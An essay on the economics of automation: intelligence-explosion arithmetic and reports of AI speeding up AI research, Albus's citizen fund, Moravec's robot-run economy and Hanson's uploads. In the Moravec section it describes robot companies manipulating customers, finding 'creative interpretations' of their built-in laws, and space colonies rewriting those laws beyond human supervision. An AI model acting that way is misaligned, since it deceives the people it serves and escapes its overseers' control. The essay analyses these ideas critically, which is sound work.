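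The chip figures contradict Solomonoff's assumption that each halving takes the same research effort, but this hardly affects his conclusion. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, increasing by a factor of roughly three million. If research effort had to rise 18-fold to keep pace, and λ is 1, then φ is about 0.8 and φ + λ is about 1.8. Each doubling would then take 57% as long as the one before, instead of half as long, and the series that began with four years would add up to 9.4 years instead of eight.

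For the economy as a whole, the same method gives a φ of about −2. If researchers increased only in proportion to general productivity, φ + λ would be about −1 and growth would slow sharply. Computing research could in principle explode while the rest of the economy got much less from its new machine researchers. But S need not be proportional to general productivity, and cheap computers could still supply those researchers in enormous numbers.

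The estimate for chips has weaknesses too. It covers a period when people did the research and companies spent heavily on equipment, so not all the progress came from researchers' thinking. φ may also fall as engineers approach physical limits.

### Returns to AI research

For artificial intelligence itself, A can stand for software efficiency. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) compares three estimates for large language models, in which the computing power needed halves every six, seven and a half, or eight months. Solomonoff had assumed four years for hardware.

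Research effort has been growing quickly, so rapid gains in efficiency don't prove that returns to research are high. A useful measure of returns is r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In Jones's formula, r is λ/(1 − φ) when φ is below 1, so r exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ does. If efficiency doubles every eight months while effort doubles every twelve, r is 1.5 and automated research would accelerate. If effort instead doubles every six months, r is 0.75 and automated research would slow down.

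In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6. Their middle estimate of 1.2 is just above the threshold, but the range also includes values below it.

It is also hard to tell what the past gains came from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model designs and training methods for a 3.7-fold gain. If large models behave the same way, forecasters have to estimate how well machines can find or create good data, as well as how well they can invent algorithms.

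Some algorithms also help only in very large models, so past progress depended partly on companies buying more computing power and would have been slower with research alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software. He expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before the scale of their models has changed much. He also calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

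### Researchers and experiments

The main dispute is over whether AI research needs computing power for experiments as much as it needs researchers. In Solomonoff's equation, all the computers work as researchers and none run experiments. Suppose instead that research combines thinking and experiments in equal shares, and that thinking increases a hundredfold while computing power for experiments stays the same. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, where the elasticity of substitution is 1, research effort rises tenfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort nearly doubles, and adding more researchers could never more than double it.

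In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported evidence on machines speeding up their own research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

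Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is Solomonoff's shrinking series with a much shorter first step. The condition for compounding is that φ + λ exceeds 1.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more cautious conclusion by dividing the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He thinks the report is strong evidence for the first stage and weaker evidence for the second. Progress doubled although the computing power used for training was growing no faster than before, which counts against the view that extra researchers are almost useless unless computing power also grows faster. But a shortage of computing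 power could limit the acceleration to several times today's pace. Davidson therefore thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before the report, but "far from inevitable".

Anthropic's progress may have doubled in speed simply because the company gained later than OpenAI did from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report by comparing the two leading companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's doubled in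 late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the best models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. A single advance such as reasoning models would speed up progress once, without starting a feedback loop.

### The drop in pretraining loss

OpenAI's own figures show a sharper acceleration. A language model learns to predict text during pretraining, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) fits a trend to them. The data cover 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, six months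 of 2026 produced as much improvement as the previous three and a half years.

This doesn't mean that research became seven times as productive. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once and use computing power that had been available all along. On this account, the curve is steep because OpenAI is working through a backlog, and it should flatten when the backlog is gone.

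The earlier, flat part of the curve is misleading for a different reason. In another post, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan also notes, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that loss leaves out this second stage. A company could therefore bend the curve by moving researchers from one stage to the other, even if its overall progress stayed the same. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code was small.

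Estimating φ + λ from the curve requires knowing how much research effort and computing power went into each model, and how much of the research the machines did. If all of these rose sharply in 2026, the returns to research may not have changed.

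## James Albus and Hans Moravec on industries run by robots

Solomonoff calculated how fast machines might improve but did not discuss who would own them. James Albus, an American engineer who designed robot control systems, had addressed ownership a decade earlier in *Peoples' Capitalism* (1976). He expected automatic factories to become enormously productive and wanted every citizen to receive a share of the profits. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, later argued that voters could get much the same result through taxes, by lowering the pension age until everyone received a pension from birth.

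### Albus's fund

Albus proposed a National Mutual Fund that would borrow from the Federal Reserve to invest in automated plants run by private companies. The fund would pay its profits to every adult citizen as a dividend. People with no savings would become part-owners of the machines that might replace them, without the government having to confiscate anyone's property.

Socialists had made similar proposals long before. The People's Policy Project (2018), an American think tank, lists examples spanning a century, including the economist Oskar Lange's "social dividend". Lange wanted collectively owned industry to pay the dividend, whereas Albus's plan kept companies private and relied on credit.

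The central bank's loan determines who owns the new factories, but creating money doesn't supply the steel and working hours needed to build them. Suppose an economy at full capacity produces goods worth $100 billion, of which people consume $80 billion and firms invest $20 billion. If the fund spends another $10 billion on factories, somebody has to consume or invest $10 billion less, and unless the government intervenes, rising prices will determine who. Albus therefore added compulsory saving to free the resources. When inflation threatened, the government would withhold part of people's income and repay it later, when the new factories were producing more goods.

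Any dividend paid in new money faces the same limit. In *A Trust Fund for Everyone* (2025), the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis promises everyone a substantial, non-inflationary dividend without new taxes or debt. People will want to spend such a dividend, so either the economy has to produce more goods or somebody else has to buy fewer.

Albus later switched from a common fund to personal accounts. *Investing in the Future* (2019), a blog essay about his last book, *Path to a Better World*, gives his figures. The government would lend each person money to invest in approved funds. At $5,000 a year, the account would be worth $1.5 million after 50 years and pay $55,000 a year. This implies a return of about 6.1% a year, with everything reinvested until the payments begin, and a yearly payment of about 3.7% of the account's value. On the same assumptions, someone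 who needed the income sooner would get much less:

| Years since the account opened | Value of the account | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $66,000 | $2,400 |
| 20 | $186,000 | $6,800 |
| 30 | $402,000 | $14,800 |
| 40 | $794,000 | $29,100 |
| 50 | $1,500,000 | $55,000 |

The accounts would therefore have to open decades before robots took most jobs. They would also be expensive. Lending $5,000 a year to each of about 310 million Americans in 2011 would have cost $1.55 trillion, roughly a tenth of national output.

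The holder also has to repay the loan. At 3% interest, the debt would reach $564,000 after 50 years, which leaves $936,000 of the $1.5 million. The plan makes money only if the investments earn more than the interest on the loan. Investments have usually done so over long periods, but some people's 50 years would end just after a crash, and the government would have to decide whether to cancel their debts.

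Albus drew charts in which the American economy kept growing at 9% a year, doubling about every eight years. The essay's author doubts that the plan could achieve this. Japan and China grew quickly while they could copy technology from richer countries, and Japan slowed once it had caught up. The author also expects much of the new money would buy shares from other investors, so total investment would hardly rise.

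Diminishing returns to capital support these doubts if the workforce is fixed. Robots that replace workers would remove that limit. At a 20% return on machines and equipment, owners who reinvested 45% of their income would get 9% growth. Albus's charts are therefore plausible only if robots can do nearly all the work. The plan could spread ownership more widely even if it didn't raise growth.

### More jobs at first, then fewer hours

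Albus did not expect robots to cause mass unemployment soon. His background paper for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), put the cost of an installed robot at $30,000 to $80,000. He estimated that each one created two to four person-years of work somewhere in the economy. The number of robots sold was growing by about 35% a year, and he argued that as long as this continued, making robots would create jobs about as fast as using them eliminated them.

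The arithmetic works only while growth is that fast, because building a robot creates work once, but the robot replaces a worker for as long as it runs. If 100 robots each do one person's job and their number grows by 35% in a year, building the 35 new robots takes about 105 person-years of work, at three each, which makes up for the 100 jobs lost. If their number grows by 10%, building the new robots takes only 30 person-years.

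Albus thought it would take many decades to convert the world's factories, at a cost equal to all existing industrial wealth. He also thought robots were many years, perhaps decades, from designing, building and repairing themselves with little human help. In the meantime, he was more worried about countries that automated too slowly. He blamed the unemployment of almost half a million American car workers on the energy crisis and foreign competition, including robots in Japan, rather than on the couple of thousand robots in American car plants.

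He suggested that the working week could later fall to 30, 20 or even 10 hours, until all work was voluntary. People would need another income by then, so he proposed employee share ownership, individual ownership of robots as a business, and "semi-public mutual fund" plans. He thought anyone who owned the equivalent of one or two robots would be financially independent.

One or two robots might not support their owner for long. The $400,000 machine in the earlier example earns its owner $20,000 a year. If manufacturers learn to make the same machine for $40,000, competition will cut its earnings to about $2,000. Goods will become cheaper too, but probably not ten times cheaper, because making them also takes land and raw materials. A share in a fund that reinvests and buys many kinds of assets would protect the owner better than a fixed number of robots.

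### What Alaska does with its dividend

Alaska set up a public fund in the year Albus's book appeared, to save some of the state's oil revenue. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts its value at $91 billion. That is about $123,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people. The fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022, but the 2026 payment is $1,200, or about 1% of each person's share.

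The fund also helps pay for Alaska's state budget, so residents' dividends compete with other state spending. If Albus's $1.5 million account paid out at Alaska's 2026 rate, its owner would receive less than $15,000 a year instead of $55,000. An advantage of Albus's later version is that personal accounts might be harder for a government to divert than a common fund.

In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require artificial intelligence companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced related legislation at about the same time. A compulsory transfer would give the public a large holding immediately, without 50 years of saving, but it would take property from existing shareholders, which Albus had tried to avoid. Schena, who studies such funds, notes that federal politicians would still have to agree on how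 to obtain the shares, what to do if their price fell and how to use the income. He doubts that they have enough consensus or discipline to manage this well.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec based his timetable for full automation on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion, as robot vision programs do, so he could estimate how much computing a program would need to match it. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he estimated a billion calculations a second, about the power of an average supercomputer at the time. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get an estimate of ten trillion calculations a second for the whole brain.

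Moravec had used the same figure in *Mind Children* (1988), where he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In *Robot* (1999) he raised the estimate to 100 trillion. He kept his figure for the retina but now multiplied it by about 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's.

This method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per unit volume as the retina, and that a program which matches the retina's output does everything useful that the retina does. Either assumption could be badly wrong, but Moravec observed that computing had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by less than seven years.

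He expected "universal" robots, which could do many different jobs by running different programs, to arrive in four generations. He measured their computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

| New ability | Date and power in 1993 | Date and power in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving around, finding and handling everyday objects | 2000–2010, 1,000 MIPS (reptile) | 2010, 3,000 MIPS (lizard) |
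| Learning from success and failure | 2010–2020, 30,000 MIPS (mammal) | 2020, 100,000 MIPS (mouse) |
| Simulating the world and rehearsing tasks | 2020–2030, 1 million MIPS (primate) | 2030, 3 million MIPS (monkey) |
| Reasoning, understanding language and designing other robots | 2030–2040, 3 million MIPS (human) | 2040, 100 million MIPS (human) |

The 1993 figure of 3 million MIPS for human-level robots is puzzling, because Moravec thought a brain needed ten trillion calculations a second, or about 10 million MIPS. The figures in the earlier rows grow about thirtyfold per decade. At that rate the last one would be 30 million, so a zero may be missing.

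Moravec illustrated the differences between generations of robots with a robot that gets stuck in an awkwardly small kitchen. A first-generation robot fails until someone changes the kitchen or the program. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and probably finds a way. A third-generation robot practises in simulation and is likely to succeed at its first physical attempt. It can also learn by watching a person. A fourth-generation robot could accept an instruction as broad as "earn a living" and work out the details.

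### The dates against 2026

Computing power has grown faster than Moravec expected. By Nvidia's figures, a graphics card that cost about $700 in 2017 could do 11 trillion calculations a second, thirteen years earlier than he had predicted in 1988 for a personal computer. Nvidia rates Jetson Thor, a computer for robots released in 2025, at about 2,000 trillion a second, which is 20 times his 1999 estimate for the brain. These are low-precision calculations, however, so the comparison overstates the machine's power.

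Robots are behind the schedule Moravec predicted. He expected the first generation to spread through factories, warehouses and offices and then into some homes, where it would clean, cook particular meals and weed lawns. He thought the second generation, due by 2020, might become the world's largest industry. Epoch AI's estimate of the supply of robot joints implies that manufacturers now make only about 17,000 humanoid robots a year. Other kinds of robot clean floors, carry goods around warehouses and drive taxis, but most are the single-purpose machines that universal robots were supposed to replace.

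People also still far outnumber factory robots. *Three Paths At The Automated Crossroads* quotes the International Federation of Robotics' count of 162 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023, up from 74 seven years earlier. If that ratio keeps doubling about every six years, there will be one robot per employee in about 2060. This is only a rough guide to when robots could replace workers, because one robot may do the work of several people or only part of one job.

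In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Dike Blair asked why robots lagged behind other artificial intelligence. Moravec said that the mechanics were already fairly good but "the computation isn't up to it". Computation has since improved far beyond what he asked for, so the delay must have other causes, such as a shortage of data about physical work or hands that are still too clumsy. Some of the methods he predicted are now in use. Engineers train robots in simulation, usually on large computers before installing the result in the robot, and robots can learn tasks from human demonstrations.

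Moravec also got the order of development wrong. He put reasoning and language in the last generation of robots, but computers became good at both before robots could handle ordinary objects reliably. His own account of the brain helps explain why. Sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning over perhaps less than 100,000, so reasoning may need much less machinery. He had noticed in 1993 that computers could play grandmaster chess while robots struggled to move the pieces.

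His economics starts with robots taking over farming and manufacturing while people go on serving one another. If computers learn office work first instead, people may keep many physical jobs for years, and wages will continue to give them a share of output.

### How money stops flowing back

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec begins his economic argument with the industrial revolution. Machines displaced millions of home workers, who competed for too few factory jobs, while the factory owners grew rich. Political reforms gradually halved working hours, so employers needed more workers and had to pay them better. He thought this remedy would not work with robots, because the working day would eventually have to shrink to almost zero hours to keep everyone usefully employed.

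People would then mostly work to entertain and look after one another, while robots ran the essential industries. Moravec argued that people in service jobs can buy food and manufactured goods only because workers in farming and manufacturing spend their wages on services, such as restaurant meals and haircuts. Robots don't buy these services, so as they replace those workers, money collects in the robot industries and becomes scarce everywhere else. In what he called the "ridiculous extreme", warehouses would fill with essential goods that nobody could afford.

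Moravec did not expect this extreme to happen, because companies also have shareholders. Robots can replace workers, but shareholders keep receiving dividends unless they sell their shares, and they can spend the money on services. The result would resemble a feudal society, with robots as serfs, shareholders as lords and everyone else competing to serve the lords. He thought the majority would refuse to live like this and vote to change the system.

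Warehouses are unlikely to fill up with unsold goods even without the vote. Companies can cut their prices, and Moravec expected prices to plummet. If prices fall by 90%, a tenth of the money buys the same goods. Companies can also produce less of what people can't afford and more of what their owners want.

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 people, 50 own robot industries that sell $100 million of goods a year. No company employs anyone, so all the revenue goes to the owners. If the owners spend $20 million on services from the other 950 people, those people earn about $21,000 each and spend it on robot-made goods. The owners buy the remaining $80 million of goods, to use themselves or to build more robots, so all the goods are sold.

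Suppose robots also become better entertainers and carers, and the owners spend only $1 million on human services. The other 950 people then earn about $1,050 each, while the owners buy $99 million of goods. Everything is again sold, but most people are now very poor unless prices have fallen steeply. Ownership of the robots matters more than the flow of money because it determines whose wants the robots serve.

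A temporary glut is still possible. If owners hoard money instead of spending or investing it, and prices fall slowly, companies may cut production even though people want the goods. Later work has more careful models of falling demand and saving.

People without shares could also produce things for one another, as they did before robots. If they still have land and tools, their living standards need not fall below what they could achieve that way. But the owners might outbid them for land to use for mines, solar panels or private parks, and then they could not even grow their own food.

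### Lowering the pension age to birth

Moravec considered Albus's idea of giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. He noted that Americans already owned most of the country's capital through pension funds. But he thought Social Security, the American state pension, could reach everyone more easily. It already transferred money from workers to retired people, and he expected it to need subsidies from general taxation as the population aged. The government could pay these subsidies from taxes on robot industries and gradually lower the retirement age.

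In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, Moravec suggested that robots would be doing all the work by 2040 and that people could then retire at birth. Like Nilsson, he wanted people to have an income without needing a job. He told Blair that he favoured redistribution "despite my free-market reflexes", because he saw no point in rewarding people for working harder when their best efforts could not match a machine's.

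The retirement age can fall only as fast as income from robots grows. Suppose a pension is worth 40% of average output per person. Paying it to the 18% or so of Americans who are over 65 would take about 7% of national output, but paying it to everyone would take 40%. The owners of capital now receive around 30% of output, so even taxing all their income would not fund a pension for everyone. If automation raised their share to 90%, a 44% tax on that income would be enough. Lowering the pension age too soon would require heavy taxes on wages, while waiting too long would leave people with neither wages nor pensions.

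Voters would also have to choose between larger pensions now and larger pensions later. At the same 20% return, a fully automated economy grows by 10% a year if owners reinvest half of their income. If taxes take a quarter of that income, the economy grows by 7.5% a year. If they take half, pensions start twice as large but growth falls to 5%. The lower tax would fund the larger pension only after about thirty years, so older voters might reasonably prefer the higher tax.

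### Oil states and the power to tax

Moravec used the rich oil states of the Persian Gulf as his example of people living well without much work. Foreign workers did most of the labour there, as robots would elsewhere, and citizens received free health care and education, along with undemanding government jobs or welfare payments. He reported that Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had spread their wealth widely among citizens within a generation. Most people seemed content, and these countries produced both high achievers and criminals.

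The comparison supports his view that people can cope without hard work, but it is weak evidence that they will vote themselves an income. The Gulf states are monarchies, whose rulers chose to share the money. In Equatorial Guinea, a small ruling group has kept most of the oil wealth, and much of the population is poor. A government that gets its revenue from oil doesn't need productive taxpayers, and neither would one that got its revenue from robots. The Gulf's foreign workers did much of the work, but they had no vote and received little of the wealth.

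Workers gained power in industrial countries partly because employers needed them and strikes were costly. Moravec credited unions with spreading the gains from earlier machines but thought their methods had "run out of steam". Under full automation, strikes would no longer be a threat. Moravec recognised that the vote would be one of the few advantages people still had, so his plan depends on governments continuing to respect elections.

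It also depends on companies being unable to move somewhere with lower taxes. Moravec argued that poor countries could catch up quickly by offering robot industries lower taxes, because the companies would no longer need trained workers. But companies could then use competing offers to push taxes down everywhere. He expected communities that taxed too heavily to lose their companies and learn to tax less, and he told Blair that international rules might be needed to protect poorer countries. Governments could also tax sales instead of production, since companies can move their factories more easily than their customers.

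### Companies with no people in them

Moravec's robot companies would have machines as managers and no employees. Existing law lets a corporation own property and make contracts without giving it a right to exist, so competitors can drive it out of business or a court can close it. He expected taxes to be each company's largest expense and human customers its main source of income. Ordinary manufactured goods would be too cheap to earn much profit, so companies would have to keep inventing new products to pay their taxes.

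Most of the customers' money would come from those taxes. If the government collects $50 million from companies and pays it out as pensions, and people spend it all, the companies get their $50 million back but have given up goods worth that much. Each company has to take part because it needs customers' money to pay its own taxes. The companies as a group would be better off without the arrangement, so it would continue only because the law required it.

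Moravec therefore wanted to build the law into the companies' software. An elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, perhaps including all of corporate law, would determine which outcomes a company's planning system rated as desirable. Companies would then aim to obey the law, though he expected them to find "creative interpretations" that people would have to correct. Law-abiding companies would withhold services from any company that broke the rules, or use force against it. Antitrust rules would limit collusion and split up any company that grew too large.

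His account of customers reveals a weakness in this system. He expected companies competing for human spending to develop detailed models of human psychology and manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Customers are also voters, so a company that can persuade people to buy a product can probably persuade them to cut its taxes or relax the rules in its software, and would benefit if they did.

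Moravec thought high taxes and the need for huge research projects would drive companies into space. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could grow into a facility of almost any size, much like NASA's lunar factory, and send new product designs back to Earth. If its parent company failed, the colony would have no customers, taxes or human supervision, and could rewrite the laws in its software. People who wanted to turn themselves into powerful machines would also have to leave Earth. They would give up their vote, their income and their right to live there in return for a payment large enough to start a home in space.

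Moravec expected these exiles to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy". If the two economies started at the same size and grew by 10% and 5% a year, the one in space would be ten times larger after about fifty years. He suggested that the companies' duty to police one another might have to expand to defending the whole planet, which Earth's smaller economy would have to pay for.

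## Robin Hanson's 1994 essay on an economy of uploaded minds

Robin Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First* supposes that uploaded people stay on Earth and look for work, whereas Moravec expected people who turned themselves into machines to leave. It concludes that uploads would multiply so fast that wages, for ordinary people as well as for uploads, would fall towards the cost of running a computer.

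### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson assumed that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest problems people will ever face, so computers would match the brain's power well before anyone could program them to think. Meanwhile, scientists would learn how small parts of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, respond to the signals they receive. They would then take a particular brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the model of each part was good enough, the upload would behave as the person had. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which programmers can do without understanding the program as long as they understand the language it uses.

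Others had proposed uploading before Hanson. Moravec's *Mind Children* described a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle predicted in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989) that a complete map of the human brain's connections was only a few decades away. He thought analysing natural brains might be faster than rediscovering the principles of intelligence. Researchers had already mapped the entire nervous system of a tiny worm, but the work was slow because people had to examine the images by eye. Merkle also noted that a working model would need the cells' electrical behaviour as well as their shapes.

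Wages depend greatly on whether human-level artificial intelligence or uploads come first. Hanson thought owning loyal, human-level artificial intelligence would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, which would leave you hardly any reason to work. If uploads came first, human minds would still be scarce and valuable when people learned to copy them.

Hanson (1990) gave a reason to expect this in *Down and Out in Nanoland*, a Usenet post that sketched the argument about three years earlier. He thought that in mining an asteroid, a single mind directing a billion simple digging machines would do worse than a thousand or a million minds with half as many machines. If so, investors would get the best return by putting much of their money into copies of people, and most people might end up living "near the edge of poverty".

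### The contract lawyer and the loan

The essay's main example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start with only her memories and skills. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings, so it doesn't need a donor.

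Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, a copy's brain and body cost $200,000, and interest is 5%. The copy owes $10,000 a year in interest, so it has $90,000 left. If the least income it would accept is $10,000, it would still want to exist at a much lower wage. Copying pays as long as

wage > least acceptable income + interest rate × cost of a copy

which here means any wage above $20,000. Every copy faces the same choice as the original. Each new lawyer lowers the wage slightly, and copying continues until the wage reaches $20,000.

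| Cost of a copy | Interest rate | Least acceptable income | Wage at which copying stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $200,000 | 5% | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| $20,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| $20,000 | 5% | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $200,000 | 20% | $10,000 | $50,000 |

These figures assume that the hardware lasts forever. If it wears out after ten years, paying off the first copy's loan in that time costs about $26,000 a year, and copying stops at $36,000.

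Other lawyers could not prevent the fall in wages by refusing to copy themselves, because the willing ones would supply as many lawyers as the market would take. Hanson's argument requires only that there be too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep their pay high. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of the new lawyers would be copies of one person.

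A copy needs no raising or schooling, so it can start work as soon as a factory has built its hardware. Hanson still expected some delay, since people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues and every workplace is different. Early uploads would have crude bodies, so he thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers.

The price of a copy affects how quickly wages fall as well as how far. In an economy with an average wage of $100,000 and a fixed amount of ordinary capital, the Cobb-Douglas formula implies that the number of workers has to increase about 214-fold for the wage to fall to $20,000. If people spend half of all output on new uploads, this takes about 37 years at $200,000 per upload and less than four years at $20,000. A single trade such as contract law needs far fewer copies, so pay there could collapse much sooner than average pay.

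### Work and leisure in the essay's third note

In a short note, Hanson sketched a model of how much people choose to work. In the model, satisfaction is roughly a product of powers of consumption and leisure, and output is roughly a product of powers of labour and other capital. Hanson gives no exponents, so we assume 0.5 for both consumption and leisure, and the usual 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital.

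In Hanson's model, working 1% longer raises output by 0.7%, however much capital there is. A richer person gains more dollars from the extra work but values each dollar less. These effects cancel, so the best choice at any level of wealth is to work about 41 of every 100 waking hours. This fits Hanson's observation that leisure had changed little over centuries of rising incomes.

According to the note, the model also explains why slave owners had so much leisure. With these exponents, someone who owns even one slave working every waking hour will stop working, because the owner's labour would add too little to be worth the lost leisure. Owning Hanson's hundred loyal machines would have the same effect.

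He also used the model to explain why people work less where income taxes are high, assuming the government spends the revenue on things that replace private income. If it takes half of all income and pays it back in equal benefits, working time falls from 41 hours to about 26. If it spends the money on something else, such as a distant war, people feel poorer and work as much as before.

The model implies that uploads will work long hours. An employee with no investments works 50 of every 100 waking hours, and a copy whose loan payments equal a quarter of what it could earn by working non-stop works about 63 of them. But the model has no minimum income, so it can't show how low wages will go, which depends on what uploads will accept.

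### Minds that accept low pay

Few people today would work for a wage that barely kept them alive. If uploads kept ordinary attitudes, copying would stop while wages were still well above that level. Hanson called this a *values limit*. A *subsistence limit* applies if a further cut in living standards would make an upload too unproductive to pay for even the lower standard.

Hanson expected the values limit to fail because copying selects for people who will accept less. In his example, most uploads stop copying when the wage falls to $20,000, but one who can live happily on $5,000 continues until it falls to $15,000. If that upload starts as one among a thousand others and its copies double in number every year, they make up about half the population after ten years. At $15,000, the others can't both repay their loans and keep the income they want.

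This selection is much faster than natural selection among people, because copies inherit their original's values almost exactly. Lenders would speed it up further by looking for capable people with unusually low demands, who are the most likely to repay. When a reader objected in 1996 that people in rich countries have fewer children, Hanson answered that subgroups with high birth rates should dominate in the long run. That might take many generations for people, but uploads could produce a new generation as soon as they had paid for the hardware.

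Hanson expected selection to favour lineages that invested in whatever gave the highest long-term return, whether a copy, a new skill or some rest. They would give up only the pleasures that cost more than they earned. Uploads that simply wanted as many copies as possible would be numerous for a while, but their copies would earn poor returns and their share of total wealth would shrink.

Attitudes to death would change for the same reason. Suppose a copy costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of earning $3 million, and otherwise goes bankrupt and loses its hardware. The average return is $300,000. A lineage that makes many such copies, with independent risks, grows by about half, although nine in ten fail. Someone who regards each failure as a death may refuse the gamble. Hanson thought that selection would favour minds who saw it as losing their memories since the last backup, much as a drunk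 person forgets a party. Selection would also work against the desire for children, because raising a child would be a poor investment when an adult copy could start work at once. Hanson thought this desire might be the hardest to change because it is deeply ingrained.

### Training, speed and the first few uploads

If no upload knows a trade, someone has to train one, and the costs resemble those of software. Training one upload for $500,000 and making a thousand copies costs $500 per copy, or $25 a year in interest at 5%. With a million copies, the interest falls to two and a half cents a year per copy. But if every copy is free to make more copies, competition drives the wage down to $20,000 and nobody recovers the training cost. Hanson therefore expected some copy families to decide centrally how many members to have, as a software company controls the sale of its program.

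Uploads could also run at different speeds. Hanson (1992), in *Lillipution Uploads*, imagined people a quarter of an inch tall who thought and moved a few hundred times faster than normal and still did physical work. He argued that a million slower minds might often be worth more than one extremely fast one, because so much useful work involves physical objects. He also cited published estimates of the computing needed to run a brain, which ranged from a trillion to a million trillion instructions a second.

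To an upload running at ten times human speed, interest of 5% a year amounts to only about half a per cent per year of its own experience. If it won't save for less than 5% per experienced year, it needs about 63% per calendar year. Hanson thought market interest rates would rise with the speed of uploads, if uploads could also make wealth grow that much faster. Ordinary people would then have a strong reason to save, because $1,000 at 63% becomes about $130,000 in ten years. Higher interest would also make the loan for each copy more expensive, and so give wages some protection.

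Scanning a brain might cost far more than copying the resulting upload. If so, the first few dozen uploads could fill most jobs before anyone else could afford to join them. They would have the experience, the reputation and perhaps the lowest costs. Hanson concluded that delaying uploading would increase inequality, since hardware would keep getting cheaper and the first uploads could multiply faster. This depends on scanning remaining expensive, because if it also became cheap during the delay, many people could start at once.

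Total wealth can rise while wages fall, and Hanson argued that nearly everyone could gain. When the wage in the whole-economy example reaches $20,000, output is 43 times its original level. If the original human population still owns all the ordinary capital and all the loans, its average investment income rises from $43,000 to about $1.8 million per person, and interest on the loans adds another $2.1 million. Reaching this point takes years of heavy saving, and people who own nothing except their ability to work are left with $20,000 or less. Hanson therefore advised readers to diversify their assets by buying mutual funds and real estate, to look for ways to sell a fraction of their future wages, and to save more if they couldn't sell any.

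### Hardware, skills and demand

Members of the Extropians mailing list, an email group for futurists, debated these claims in December 1999 and July 2000. In *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) put forward for criticism the premise that uploads would become cheap enough to undercut human workers while human labour was still valuable, and long before most people could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. If so, companies would create most of the first uploads, which would have a head start.

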